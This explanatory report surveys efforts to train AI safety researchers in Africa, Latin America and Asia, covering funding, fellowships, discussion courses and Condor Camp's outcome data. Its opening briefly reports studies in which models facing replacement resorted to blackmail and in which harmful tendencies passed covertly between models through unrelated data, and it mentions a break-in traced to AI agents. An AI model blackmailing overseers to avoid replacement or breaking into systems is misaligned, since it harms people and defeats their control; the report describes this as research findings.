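# Building AI Safety Research Capacity Outside the Major AI-Developing Countries

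## Where AI safety research is done, and what keeps others out

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers disagree about which harms the term should cover. Some mean mainly catastrophic risk, meaning thousands of deaths or a comparable economic loss, while others also include harms such as lost jobs and discrimination. Most of the work takes place in a small number of universities, companies, non-profit organisations and government bodies in the United States and Europe. Since about 2022, groups in Africa, Latin America and Asia have set up courses, camps, fellowships and research centres to train people outside those places. Some of the researchers involved argue that the field overlooks dangers that arise outside rich countries.

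Technical safety researchers study how AI models come to behave as they do and how to make them safer. For example, fellows at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, trained a "student" model on number sequences that a "teacher" model had produced. The student picked up the teacher's preference for owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the fellows filtered the data, but only when both models had the same base model.

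Researchers judge a model's risks with evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do. Anthropic fellows, for example, tested models from several developers in scenarios where the model faced replacement or a conflict of goals, and found that models resorted to harmful actions, including blackmail. Governance research deals with law, standards and institutions, including questions such as who should test a model before its release and what a company must disclose.

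The "Global South" means the countries of Africa and Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia and Oceania. The label is economic and political, so it excludes Australia. "Global Majority" covers much the same countries, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines it partly by a history of social and economic marginalisation. The major developer countries are those where companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They are chiefly the United States and China, with the United Kingdom as a centre of research. Writers sometimes count China in the Global South, but it belongs with the developers when the question is who does AI research. Okolo and Raji name it as the notable exception to the West's hold on computing, data and expertise.

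### Researchers, organisations and money

The best figures by country come from published articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University in Washington, uses a machine-learning classifier to pick out safety articles from a very large collection of scholarly literature. The five leading countries for 2019 to 2024 in ETO's *AI safety* data are these:

| Country | Safety articles | Share of all safety articles | Share of highly cited safety articles | Citations per article |
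|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 13.0 |

Canada, Australia, France, Italy and Japan fill the rest of the top ten. No African or Latin American country is in that group or in the top ten for highly cited articles, where Singapore and South Korea replace France and Japan. Of the ten most productive organisations, seven are American, two Chinese and one German. India's yearly output grew almost sixteenfold over the period, but its articles drew about a quarter of the citations that American ones did. Part of that gap exists because recent papers have had less time to collect citations.

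ETO defines safety very broadly, acknowledges that its classifier produces false positives, and covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, which excludes work published solely in Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese or French. Successive editions are also hard to compare. For 2018 to 2023, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gave the United States 30% of about 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. That is more than the American total for the later period, when more articles were published overall. Something in the counting must have changed, so the drop from 30% to 21% is not evidence of American decline.

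There is no good count by country of people working on AI safety. In spring 2026, a contractor for MATS, a large research fellowship in Berkeley and London, spent several weeks listing every safety organisation with its headcount and spending. The contractor's notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), explain some of the difficulty: the same person may hold posts at several organisations, contractors are hard to count, and many groups spend only part of their effort on AI. The estimate for Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers across several causes, was 10 to 25%. A lecturer in Nairobi or São Paulo who works on safety in an ordinary computer science department would probably not appear in such a list.

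AI safety funding is easier to trace to funders than to recipients. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a grant-making platform, lists Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest, with $409 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The next largest for 2026 are the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million), Longview Philanthropy ($200 million), and Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation (up to about $100 million each). Manifund says the figures are often best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Of these five, only Astralis names a region outside the United States and Europe as a priority. It funds safety capacity in Asia, including a hub in Singapore. Nobody seems to have calculated how much money reaches Africa or Latin America.

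Government funding is concentrated in a similar set of countries. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) lists $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, and $74 million for ARIA, a British research agency. Canada follows with $36.5 million, the US National Science Foundation with $20 million and Australia with $19.7 million. One author compiled these figures, so they will have gaps, but other evidence also shows Britain's influence in the field. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) reported that this influence is growing, and the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a joint scientific assessment, is based at the AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

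AI policy work is somewhat more dispersed. *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, found that most recorded AI policy initiatives were in high-income countries, especially in the United States and Europe, but that activity was growing in Latin America, South Asia and, more recently, Africa.

### The usual way in

Newcomers to AI safety usually pass through a series of programmes, each harder to enter than the last. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships by how ready an applicant should be and by track (technical, policy or general).

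People normally start with an introductory course, which involves several weeks of set readings with a discussion group and is often online and free. Distance matters least at this stage, though not everyone has a good internet connection. Okolo and Raji cite internet use of 37% in Africa and 27% in low-income countries, compared with 67% worldwide. The reading is mostly in English. Participants also give up their evenings without pay, which is easier for a student with family support than for someone with two jobs.

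After the course, a beginner joins a short camp or a part-time project, hoping to produce a first piece of work to show. A camp may require an air fare and a week or more off work. A remote project requires neither, but it needs a supervisor, who may well be many time zones away. In a city where nobody does this research, a beginner has no colleagues nearby to point out that the question is outdated or the experiment is flawed.

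Mentored fellowships matter most for a career. A junior researcher spends some months on a project supervised by an established researcher, usually with a stipend. In MATS's *Summer 2025* programme, fellows worked full time for 10 to 12 weeks in the main phase and could then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts, roughly 80% of those who applied for an extension received one. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month, housing, meals and travel, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others. *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* advertised a nine-week programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with $10,000 and free housing for fellows from elsewhere.

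So the main obstacle is getting a place, not paying for it. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant recorded spending 22 unpaid hours on a single MATS application: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions from particular mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. The applicant received no offer and put the acceptance rate at around 5 to 8%. MATS also required two references, which are much harder to find where no one works in the field than in Berkeley.

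The programme was in person, so most foreign applicants needed permission to enter the country. Applications for the autumn 2026 round closed on 7 June and the fellowship began on 28 September, which left sixteen weeks for selection, offers and visas. Figures on how many fellows lose places to visa refusals or delays do not seem to be public, so it is unclear how large this barrier is compared with the others.

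Finding a job is another barrier. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that safety organisations hire very selectively because they have too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. Graduates of any new training programme, wherever it is, therefore enter the most crowded part of the job market. Those from outside the main centres must also move or find work at home. The wiki page *AI Talent Concentration* gives the fee for an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, as $100,000, up from between $2,000 and $5,000.

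Safety researchers have few potential employers in their home countries. Google, Microsoft and IBM have opened laboratories in the Global South, but those in sub-Saharan Africa are in only three cities, Accra, Nairobi and Johannesburg, and those in South America are only in Brazil, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. These are general AI laboratories, and a safety researcher might find no suitable post there. People who are trained well may therefore move abroad. Okolo and Raji call this brain drain, and cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad.

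### Why computing power matters for testing

Almost no research institution, even in rich countries, can afford to train a leading model from scratch; Okolo and Raji cite a projection that training one will cost $1 billion by 2027. Testing a finished model costs far less, but still much more than most university departments in poorer countries can spend.

Researchers need a copy of a model on their own machines to examine its internal workings or to check whether further training can remove its safeguards. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory just to load, and a common type of data-centre chip holds 80. Other models run only on the developer's servers, and researchers pay to use them.

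A model may answer the same question differently each time, so one answer is weak evidence of how it behaves. If a model does something dangerous once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Testing twenty scenarios on four models in three languages would therefore take about 720,000 attempts, whereas a paper on regulation can be written on a laptop.

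The MATS budget gives an idea of how much computing such research uses. In autumn 2026, each fellow could spend $8,000 a month on computing, or roughly $18,000 over ten weeks, in addition to the stipend. Researchers without a local data centre can rent chips over the internet, but they still have to pay for them.

There are few regional figures. According to Okolo and Raji, the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, while many universities in Global Majority countries lack advanced computing resources. Counting data centres is a crude measure because it treats those used for ordinary web hosting the same as those full of AI chips. The gap in chips suitable for AI safety research is probably wider.

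### An older community: the Deep Learning Indaba

Africa does have AI researchers. The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African machine learning gathering founded in 2017, is several years older than the safety programmes and much larger in scale. Its local offshoots, called IndabaX, were active in 47 countries in 2025, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *Impact Report 2025* (2026). The organisers also run a large mentorship scheme, and in 2025 they published their first fully peer-reviewed proceedings. They describe that year as their turn from growth to quality and sustainability. Devon Jarvis, the runner-up for their 2026 doctoral award, began learning machine learning as a volunteer at the Indaba in 2017. He has since finished a doctorate and set up a computational neuroscience laboratory without leaving the continent.

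The Indaba's mission is to strengthen African AI in general, and safety is not among the six areas by which it measures its impact. Still, some of the work it honours is close to safety research. Hellina Hailu Nigatu won a 2026 award for tests of gender bias in machine translation for Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya, which she and her team built in those languages rather than adapting English ones. Akinbobola Adegboyega won another for a study of how four language models handle emotion when they translate Yorùbá, in which he identified six kinds of failure. Many safety researchers would call both projects evaluations, though others would class them as work on fairness or language technology.

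The safety programmes are younger and narrower than the Indaba, which has had years to build up its own mentors, and they rely more on people abroad. When AI Safety South Africa hosted a group of research fellows in 2026, it had support from mentors at groups such as the Stanford AI Lab and Google DeepMind, according to the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University. The safety programmes add a route from general machine-learning skill to safety problems, and introductions to the people already working on them.

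### Two reasons for training people elsewhere

Advocates of this training give two reasons for it. The first is that able people live everywhere, but the present route into the field favours those who can get to Berkeley or London, know someone who will vouch for them and can afford to work unpaid. The second is that the field overlooks some risks. Developers build and test AI systems in one setting and people use them in many others, where the languages, institutions and likely abuses differ. Researchers who know those places may notice dangers that others would not think to look for.

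Either claim could be true without the other. A fellowship might send twenty Kenyans to London to work on the same questions as everyone else there, which would address the first complaint but not the second. A single researcher in Nairobi, with no training programme involved, might find a serious failure that nobody had looked for. Evidence for the first claim comes from what participants went on to do and whether they would have done it anyway, while evidence for the second comes from the research findings.

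## Local courses built on shared curricula: South Africa, Nepal and New Zealand

A discussion course is the cheapest form of AI safety training, and a local group can run one without writing any teaching material. The two most widely used curricula come from BlueDot Impact and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). BlueDot, a non-profit based in London, runs free online courses and posts the reading lists on its website. Some local groups still use the courses' former name, AI Safety Fundamentals. CeSIA publishes the AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook.

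The organisers of a local course choose a curriculum, advertise through a university or student society and sort applicants into groups of five to ten. Members read for two or three hours a week and then meet for about two hours. A facilitator asks questions, draws out quiet members and corrects misunderstandings. The facilitator has to know the readings well but need not be a researcher. Many groups meet for eight weeks, then allow four more for a project.

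Organisers can get help with most of this. CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* offers guides for facilitators, advice on adapting the curriculum and joint certificates. The certificates usually go to people who attend at least 80% of sessions, take part in discussion and hand in a project. Nie (2024), in *AI Governance*, provides slides and activities from a course at Sciences Po in Paris, built around BlueDot's 2023 governance readings, which anyone may adapt with credit. Groups in India, Latin America, Hungary and Norway have already taught from the Atlas. Some courses are very small. For example, AI Safety UAE's *Literacy Working Group* advertised an eight-week Atlas course in Dubai for at most ten people.

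### What BlueDot Impact teaches

Most people begin with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. BlueDot Impact divides the course into five units:

1. *The Race to AGI*: what is at stake, and why competing companies and countries find it hard to coordinate. Participants also discuss the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI traced to its own AI agents.
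2. *Drivers of AI Progress*: what makes models more capable, what they can do and how progress might speed up.
3. *Pathways to Harm*: loss of human control over AI, authoritarian rule and the misuse of biology.
4. *Strategies for the AGI Transition*: competing plans for reducing those dangers, including slowing development, and objections to them.
5. *Start Contributing*: each participant picks an area and makes a plan.

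BlueDot revises this material often. In April 2026, the third unit had separate parts on gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI takes over economic and political work) and the collapse of critical infrastructure, but neither topic has its own part now. A local organiser who reuses last year's slides may therefore be teaching an outdated version of the course.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours and assumes that participants know roughly how developers train language models. The first unit introduces the problem, and the second covers ways to train safer models, such as choosing better data or training a model towards the answers people prefer. In the third, on evaluations, participants pick Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and look at how that company tests its models for danger. The fourth covers interpretability, the attempt to work out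 what happens inside a model. In the fifth, participants assume that some harmful model will get through and consider how to limit the damage. The last unit is again about next steps.

The governance course has grown from the 25 hours listed in BlueDot's general overview to the 40 listed in BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, taken over six days or six weeks. In August 2026, its first unit covered how to judge claims about the newest models, including those in the safety documents that developers publish with them. Participants then mapped who holds power over AI development and who depends on whom, compared proposals for governing it, and considered how governance would work if AI progress became very fast. The fifth unit covered disputed questions, such as whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download and who, if anyone, should slow development down. BlueDot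 had marked several parts of that unit as unfinished. The sixth unit helped participants decide where they could have some influence.

### What the Atlas teaches

BlueDot selects articles by many writers, whereas the Atlas team writes its own explanations, at a length of more than 600 pages. Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Atlas*, arrange the subject in nine chapters:

| Chapter | Main content |
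|---|---|
| Capabilities | Why models improve with more data and computing power, and how to measure their generality |
| Risks | Misuse by people, misalignment (systems failing in unintended ways) and harm from AI's interaction with other complex systems |
| Strategies | An overview of responses to each kind of risk |
| Governance | Rules within companies, national law and international agreements |
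| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether people can keep control of it |
| Specification | Why developers find it hard to tell a system exactly what they want |
| Generalization | How a system can learn a goal its developers did not intend |
| Scalable oversight | How people might supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check |
| Interpretability | Methods for examining a model's internal workings |

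The Atlas overlaps heavily with BlueDot. The main practical difference is that the Atlas is one continuous text, which suits beginners, but groups using it depend on a small team to keep it current. That team had one full-time member in early 2025. Its funding appeal on Manifund, *AI Safety Atlas*, reported more than 400 students in six months, and CeSIA's *Impact* later put the total above 1,000.

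### Three local courses

In June 2025 AI Safety South Africa (2025), a non-profit that also runs a research fellowship in Cape Town, invited applications for two 12-week courses. One was on governance and the other on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Both were due to start on 30 June, online and in Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg and Pretoria. Their source material at the time, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course* and *AI Governance Course*, was the same length, with eight weeks of discussion and a four-week project in each course.

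The application form shows only what the organisers planned. A staff biography in Manifund's *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025) is better evidence that they run such courses. It credits Imaan Khadir with leading operations for two AI Safety Fundamentals courses of more than 100 participants each. The biography gives no dates, so these may be the June 2025 courses or earlier ones, and it doesn't specify whether "participants" enrolled or finished. Even so, teaching 100 people in groups of eight takes about thirteen groups and enough facilitators to lead them, which requires much more organisation than an informal reading group.

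AI Safety Nepal is at an earlier stage. Its first event, in Kathmandu, was open to people without a technical background and took registrations until 10 May (AI Safety Nepal, 2026). More than 70 people applied within a week and the organisers chose 50, according to their appeal on Manifund. Over 85% said they would be interested in a longer fellowship, which is encouraging, though saying so at a launch event required no commitment.

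The organisers then planned a five-week, in-person fellowship using the Atlas. Participants would meet in groups of five with an experienced researcher or engineer. They would have to cover almost two chapters a week and also start a technical or policy project in the final weeks. The organisers would pick the three to five best projects and support them for another three months with mentors and computing power. They budgeted $5,527 for the fellowship and $5,500 for the mentoring. Months after the first supporters had commented on the appeal, it still showed $8,118 left to raise and no sign that the fellowship had begun. There is a record of the launch event taking place, but not of any other part of the plan.

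Students in Christchurch ran an eight-week course in person, using BlueDot's materials. New Zealand is a rich country, so their experience is a limited guide to running a course in a poor one, but it shows what a few people can do far from Berkeley or London. About nine people attended each week, most of them computer science students. One organiser estimated that the work took roughly 150 hours, or about 17 hours per participant. A second round should take less time because the slides are already made.

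The university's computer science society found most of the participants, an effective altruism group gave some money, and a regional AI safety organisation advised on marketing. The organiser had not felt ready to teach but concluded that this mattered less than expected. Many participants had come because AI interested them and knew little about safety, and BlueDot's readings covered too little of the case for worrying about it. The organisers planned to spend the first week of the next round on that case. Participants also sat with their friends and held back opinions they were unsure of.

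### Who finishes, and what they do next

None of the three groups seems to have published a completion rate. The Christchurch figure of nine is weekly attendance, with no record of how many signed up. One of the Christchurch organisers thought the course had probably made a large difference to the career plans of several students, including the organiser, but did not say what any of them went on to do. According to his Manifund biography, Leo Hyams, the director of AI Safety South Africa, has supported at least ten people in major career decisions to move into AI safety, including a software engineer at BlueDot, a MATS fellow and people with papers at two leading AI conferences. This is an achievement for a small organisation, but the biography does not connect it to the courses, and some of the ten might have made the same move without help.

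BlueDot has far more graduates but provides little more information about them. Its pages give totals of 5,000, 10,000 and 12,000 people trained, presumably because it updated them at different times. BlueDot says that "100s" of its 10,000 or more now work on making AI go well, which would be between 2% and 10%. Longterm Wiki's summary of BlueDot's home page gives a much higher figure, with 25% of graduates reporting that they landed "impactful roles" within six months. The figures could both be true if only a minority of the people trained count as graduates, or if "impactful" is a generous category. Both come from BlueDot itself, and the 25% relies on graduates' accounts of their own jobs.

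Satisfaction is easier to measure than impact. *Better Futures Fellowship*, the page of a related remote programme, reports 2,361 applicants, over 1,000 participants and an average recommendation score of 8.97 out of 10 across eleven rounds of AI safety courses. But people who liked a course may still do nothing with it. Estimating counterfactual impact would require following similar applicants who did not get a place, and nobody appears to have done this for any of these courses.

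There is a little evidence that the courses spread. Three of the five organisers of AI Safety Nepal had taken BlueDot courses, and Khadir had taught on one. So at least some participants went on to teach others in places where BlueDot has no office, which a count of jobs at AI companies would not include.

### What discussion can and cannot teach

A good discussion course teaches people the field's vocabulary and main arguments, and gives them some idea of where they might fit. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer wrote that he came away with a "working map" of areas he had not looked at before, and that the interpretability unit changed what he was working on.

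It could not have taught him to program. Applicants to the 2025 governance course were told that it would not teach programming or machine learning, and BlueDot says its present one includes no full-time research placement. After a unit on evaluations, a participant can explain the difference between what a model is able to do and what it tends to do. To design a test, though, a researcher has to write the code, notice when the model has misread the question, work out whether a surprising result is a bug, and throw away a week's work if it is. People learn this by doing it while someone experienced watches. The course also takes only 25 to 40 hours, about one working week, while a MATS fellow works full time for at least ten weeks.

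BlueDot teaches practical work in a separate 30-hour project course, where participants build something with weekly advice from an expert. They can also apply for grants to pay for computing, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*. Many local courses end with four-week projects that serve the same purpose on a smaller scale, if the group can find someone to supervise them. Some of the Christchurch students got the most from a session built around a video in which Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, writes a small language model from scratch. This suggests that some students want more technical work than readings alone provide.

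### Whose priorities?

If groups everywhere teach from the same material, they may also adopt the priorities of the people who compiled it. The reading lists give this objection some support. Of the 34 different titles on eight of BlueDot Impact's lists, two name a country (China and the United Kingdom), and none names anywhere in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The lists cover only part of the three courses, and a title is a rough guide to what an article contains. Still, the omission is hard to excuse in *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, a BlueDot governance unit that one would expect to cover countries that depend on AI built elsewhere. Its set readings include a piece on how China views AI risks, another on how Britain can keep its leadership in AI governance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

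BlueDot tells applicants that its governance course "draws heavily on US examples", alongside Britain, the European Union, China and international coordination. BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025) presented international work as "foreign policy approaches to promoting AI safety internationally", a framing that suits an official in Washington better than one in Kathmandu. In the technical course, all four companies that participants can choose to study are American-owned.

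The dangers vary less by region than the institutions do. BlueDot Impact's *Pathways to Harm* assigns readings on bioterrorism, on AI systems overpowering humanity and on small groups using AI to seize power. A pandemic would reach poor countries as well as rich ones. The reading on AI-enabled coups, which BlueDot assigns in all three courses, may well matter more in countries where armies have recently overthrown governments than in Britain. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*, a Nigerian participant who works on science and innovation valued the course's attention to incentives, coordination failures and institutional capacity.

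The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) offered a very different course, designed in Africa. It covered AI ethics and policy in Africa over twelve weeks, cost 6,000 rand and had 20 places. Topics included African ethical frameworks, regional economic integration, gender, privacy and social justice. Judging by the topic lists, students might not discuss loss of control in this course or African regulation in BlueDot's.

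The Atlas team gives the best reply to the objection in its appeal on Manifund. The team argues that newcomers need a shared foundation because otherwise each of them spends many hours piecing together the same ideas, and people in the field keep forgetting and rediscovering what is already known. A researcher in Lagos who wants to show that the field has missed something must first know what it has covered. Fellowship selectors will also expect applicants from any country to know the standard arguments.

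This justifies teaching the common core, but not limiting a course to it. The Christchurch organisers decided to rework their opening week after one round, and a group in Johannesburg could as easily spend one week in eight on African cases. ILINA, a seminar and research fellowship for Africans, has gone further and written its own syllabus. Language barriers are harder for a small group to address. The Atlas team put Mandarin first in its translation plans and had volunteers for French, German and Portuguese. These translations would help in Brazil and much of West Africa but not in Nepal.

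## Condor Camp: a one-week camp taken from Brazil to South Africa

Condor Camp was a residential camp that introduced university students to AI safety in about a week. The Condor Initiative, a non-profit, started it for Brazilian students and took it to South Africa in November 2024. Participants spent whole days with researchers and other students new to the subject, whereas people on an evening course can drop out partway through. The organisers also published more about what participants did afterwards than the course organisers in South Africa, Nepal and New Zealand did, although their figures need careful reading.

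### How the camp worked

The organisers looked for able students who were curious about AI safety but had no clear way into it. They planned to advertise at leading African universities and took advice from recruiters at similar programmes. They preferred newcomers because a student who already intends to work in the field will probably do so without a camp.

Condor Camp's funding proposal for South Africa described a camp of seven full days for 22 students, with six speakers, four organisers and three volunteers. Students would attend lectures on governance and alignment, do practical exercises with the speakers' help and give short talks to one another. In career workshops they would work out what to do next, and each would develop a project to continue at home. An earlier camp in Mexico City had a similar programme, with career panels and "office hours" with the experts, according to *Condor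 Camp*, a report from FGV, the Brazilian university that sent seven of the students.

The organisers knew that students might enjoy the week and then do nothing, so they budgeted $8,000 for small project grants. They also asked AI Safety Cape Town, now AI Safety South Africa, to stay in touch with the students afterwards, tell them about openings and encourage them to apply for something within 6 to 12 months. The organisers also worried that the ideas might seem too strange, so they planned to present them scientifically and invite criticism.

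A week-long camp could change a student's plans but could not teach much research skill. To build those skills, the Condor Initiative worked with ML4Good, which runs technical boot camps. *Applications are open for ML4Good Brasil July 2024* announced their joint boot camp, which offered ten intensive days of training in deep learning, the method behind modern AI models, to people who could already write some code.

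### From Brazil to other countries

Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer who works on AI governance, cofounded Condor Camp to give talented Brazilians the skills and contacts to enter that field. The students were Brazilian, but Condor Camp's *Condor Global Southeast Asia* page lists Oxford and Mexico City as well as São Paulo among the earlier locations. The page also invited people to express interest in a three-day camp in Singapore in December 2024, but there is no public sign that it took place.

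Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) describes a summer programme on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, which can include pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By the third camp, probably in February 2024, the focus had narrowed to AI safety. According to FGV, that camp had 17 places for Brazilians, and students from FGV's school of applied mathematics took seven. Two participants from earlier camps returned, one as a mentor and the other as a facilitator.

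### What the Brazilian follow-up found

The organisers contacted the third cohort six months after its camp and the second cohort after twelve, and 70% replied. Condor Camp reported these results for its Brazilian work:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| In an AI safety position | 4% |
| Engaged in AI safety research | 23% |
| Working on community building | 25% |
| Shifted towards an AI safety career | 32% |
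| Found the camp very helpful for their career | 47% |
| Thought similar outcomes unlikely or very unlikely without the camp (latest cohort only) | 82% |

The first row describes jobs and the last describes opinions, so they are different kinds of evidence. Condor Camp's two examples of positions were a research assistant at GovAI, a British research centre, and a fellow at SPAR, a part-time research programme. If those two people make up the whole 4%, the percentages refer to about 50 people. "Engaged in research" could mean anything from a weekend project to a published paper. The examples of research were attempts to replicate existing results and work applying control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, to AI safety.

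Some outcomes are more concrete. Two students wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability and got a class on the subject started in their degree programme at FGV in Rio de Janeiro. João Lucas Duim and Juan Belieni, who had both taken part in Condor Camps, are listed as board members of LANAIS, a Latin American AI safety network.

In the follow-up survey, 76% of respondents agreed that the camp had contributed to their progress in AI safety, but only 70% of those contacted replied. The true share among everyone contacted could therefore be anywhere from 53% (0.76 × 0.70), if none of the others would have agreed, to 83%, if all of them would have. The lower end is more plausible than the upper one, because people who have moved on to other things have less reason to answer a survey about AI safety.

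Agreement was also higher in the latest cohort, at 90%, so it must have been lower in the one before, at 62% if equal numbers replied from each. The camp may have improved, or its focus on AI safety may have suited the question better. But the organisers waited twice as long to survey the earlier cohort, whose enthusiasm may have faded. They could tell these explanations apart by asking the third cohort again after a year, but no such results seem to be public.

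### What happened in South Africa

Twenty-four people attended the South African camp. Carmen Csilla Medina, the director of the Condor Initiative, posted the results on Manifund, mostly as percentages, which are easier to judge when converted back into numbers of people.

Eight participants (33%) applied for entry-level positions, including fellowships at Anthropic and Impact Academy. All eight passed the first screening and two reached later stages, but Medina did not report any offers. These are some of the most credible results in the update, because the people judging the applications had no reason to favor the camp.

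Six participants (25%) worked on what Medina called AI safety infrastructure. She appears to mean starting student groups, since four participants founded the first AI safety group at Witwatersrand, in Johannesburg, and two founded the first at Stellenbosch. The 25% and the two groups are therefore probably the same result. A student group can introduce many more people to the subject than the camp did, but only if it continues after its founders graduate. Medina did not say how many members the groups had.

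Two more participants (8%) worked on evaluations for the UK's AI Security Institute through AI Safety Cape Town. According to its *Community Update*, the group had a team developing tests of what AI systems can do on their own. The camp may have brought them to that team, or they may have known it already. Either way, the local group deserves some of the credit because it had the contract and the people to supervise the work.

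These percentages can't be added together, because the same student might have applied for a fellowship, founded a group and worked on evaluations. Between 8 and 16 people did at least one of the three.

### How many people answered?

The organisers also surveyed participants before and after the camp about what might keep them out of AI safety. The number worried about lacking knowledge fell from 15 to 8, which Condor Camp reported as a fall from 60% to 32%. The number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10.

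Fifteen people are 60% of 25 and eight are 32%, so the organisers divided both counts by 25, although only 24 people attended. Answers to another question suggest that fewer people responded after the camp. When asked to compare the camp with similar experiences, seven participants gave it 3 out of 5. Condor Camp reported their share as 38.89%, which matches seven out of 18. The average score on that question, 4.06, also fits 18 answers (73 ÷ 18).

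If only 18 people answered the questions about barriers after the camp, the organisers should have divided the later counts by 18. The last column below shows the results of that division, which are inferred from the published numbers rather than reported by Condor Camp.

| Worry | Before the camp | After, as reported | After, if 18 people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 of 25 (60%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
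| Lack of contacts | 11 of 25 (44%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Unclear career path | 11 of 25 (44%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Funding | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |

The fall in worry about knowledge shrinks from 28 percentage points to 16, and the rise in worry about funding grows from 20 points to 36. Worry about career paths no longer falls, and worry about contacts rises slightly. In the worst case, all seven people missing from the second survey still felt they knew too little, which would bring the total to 15 out of 25, the same as before the camp.

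Another possible explanation is that people who had never been to a similar programme skipped the comparison question but answered the rest. The camp's overall rating of 4.71 out of 5 is weak evidence for this, because 17 or 24 whole-number scores can produce that average but 18 cannot. So the number of answers probably varied from question to question, and the reported fall to 32% could be right. The organisers could have settled this by printing the number of answers beside each result. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, a report on a hackathon in Colombia, does give its numbers. It reports that 33 people came on the first day, and that 2 of the 13 attendees who answered the pre-event survey had published AI safety work.

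Even a complete set of answers would leave the meaning of the changes unclear. After a week on a subject, students will usually feel that they know more about it, whatever the quality of the teaching. They may also want to please the hosts who fed and housed them. The rise in worry about funding is more convincing because it does not flatter the hosts. Students may have learned how few paid positions there are, which is useful to know before choosing a career, so the rise need not mean that the camp did harm. But the shortage also means that interest alone would not get them into the field.

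### What would they have done anyway?

The counterfactual impact of a camp is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so Condor Camp tried to estimate it by asking the latest Brazilian cohort how likely they would have been to achieve similar outcomes without the camp, and 82% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

This figure is based on few people. It represents 14 students if all 17 Brazilians at the third camp answered, or 9 if 11 answered. The question is also hard to answer well, because students don't know which lecture, friend or online course would have caught their attention without the camp. The words "similar outcomes" add another difficulty, because a student who had achieved very little could still truthfully say that the camp was responsible for it.

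Even accurate answers would not show that the camp caused 82% of the outcomes. If ten students each had a 30% chance of reaching the same position by another route, all ten could accurately answer "unlikely", yet on average three would have reached it anyway.

The choice of students affects the estimate in both directions. The camp sought people new to AI safety, so fewer of them should already have been on their way into the field. But it also sought talented students at strong universities, who are more likely than most to find opportunities on their own. For example, a mathematics student at FGV who missed the camp might have come across AI safety a year later anyway.

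José Pedro Faustino, a student of mathematics and computer science at the University of São Paulo, first heard about AI safety at Condor Camp, according to Dovetail's *Contributors*. He later received a grant to study deep learning, then created and taught CondorXL, a deep learning course for former camp participants, and joined Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematical foundations of AI agents. This sequence makes it plausible that the camp mattered a great deal to him, but he is only one case, and people who stay in the field are much easier to find than those who leave it.

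As with the discussion courses, following up applicants who narrowly missed a place would give better evidence. But rejected applicants may be weaker or less committed, so drawing lots for the places among a larger group of suitable students would give a fairer comparison.

Even then, one small camp would not be enough. If a lottery chose 24 of 48 students to attend, and eight of those who attended later applied for a fellowship compared with four of the others, the camp would appear to have doubled the application rate. The difference would be 17 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about −7 to +41, so the camp might have had no effect. The same results across four such camps would narrow the range to roughly 5 to 29 points, which would be good evidence that the camps had helped.

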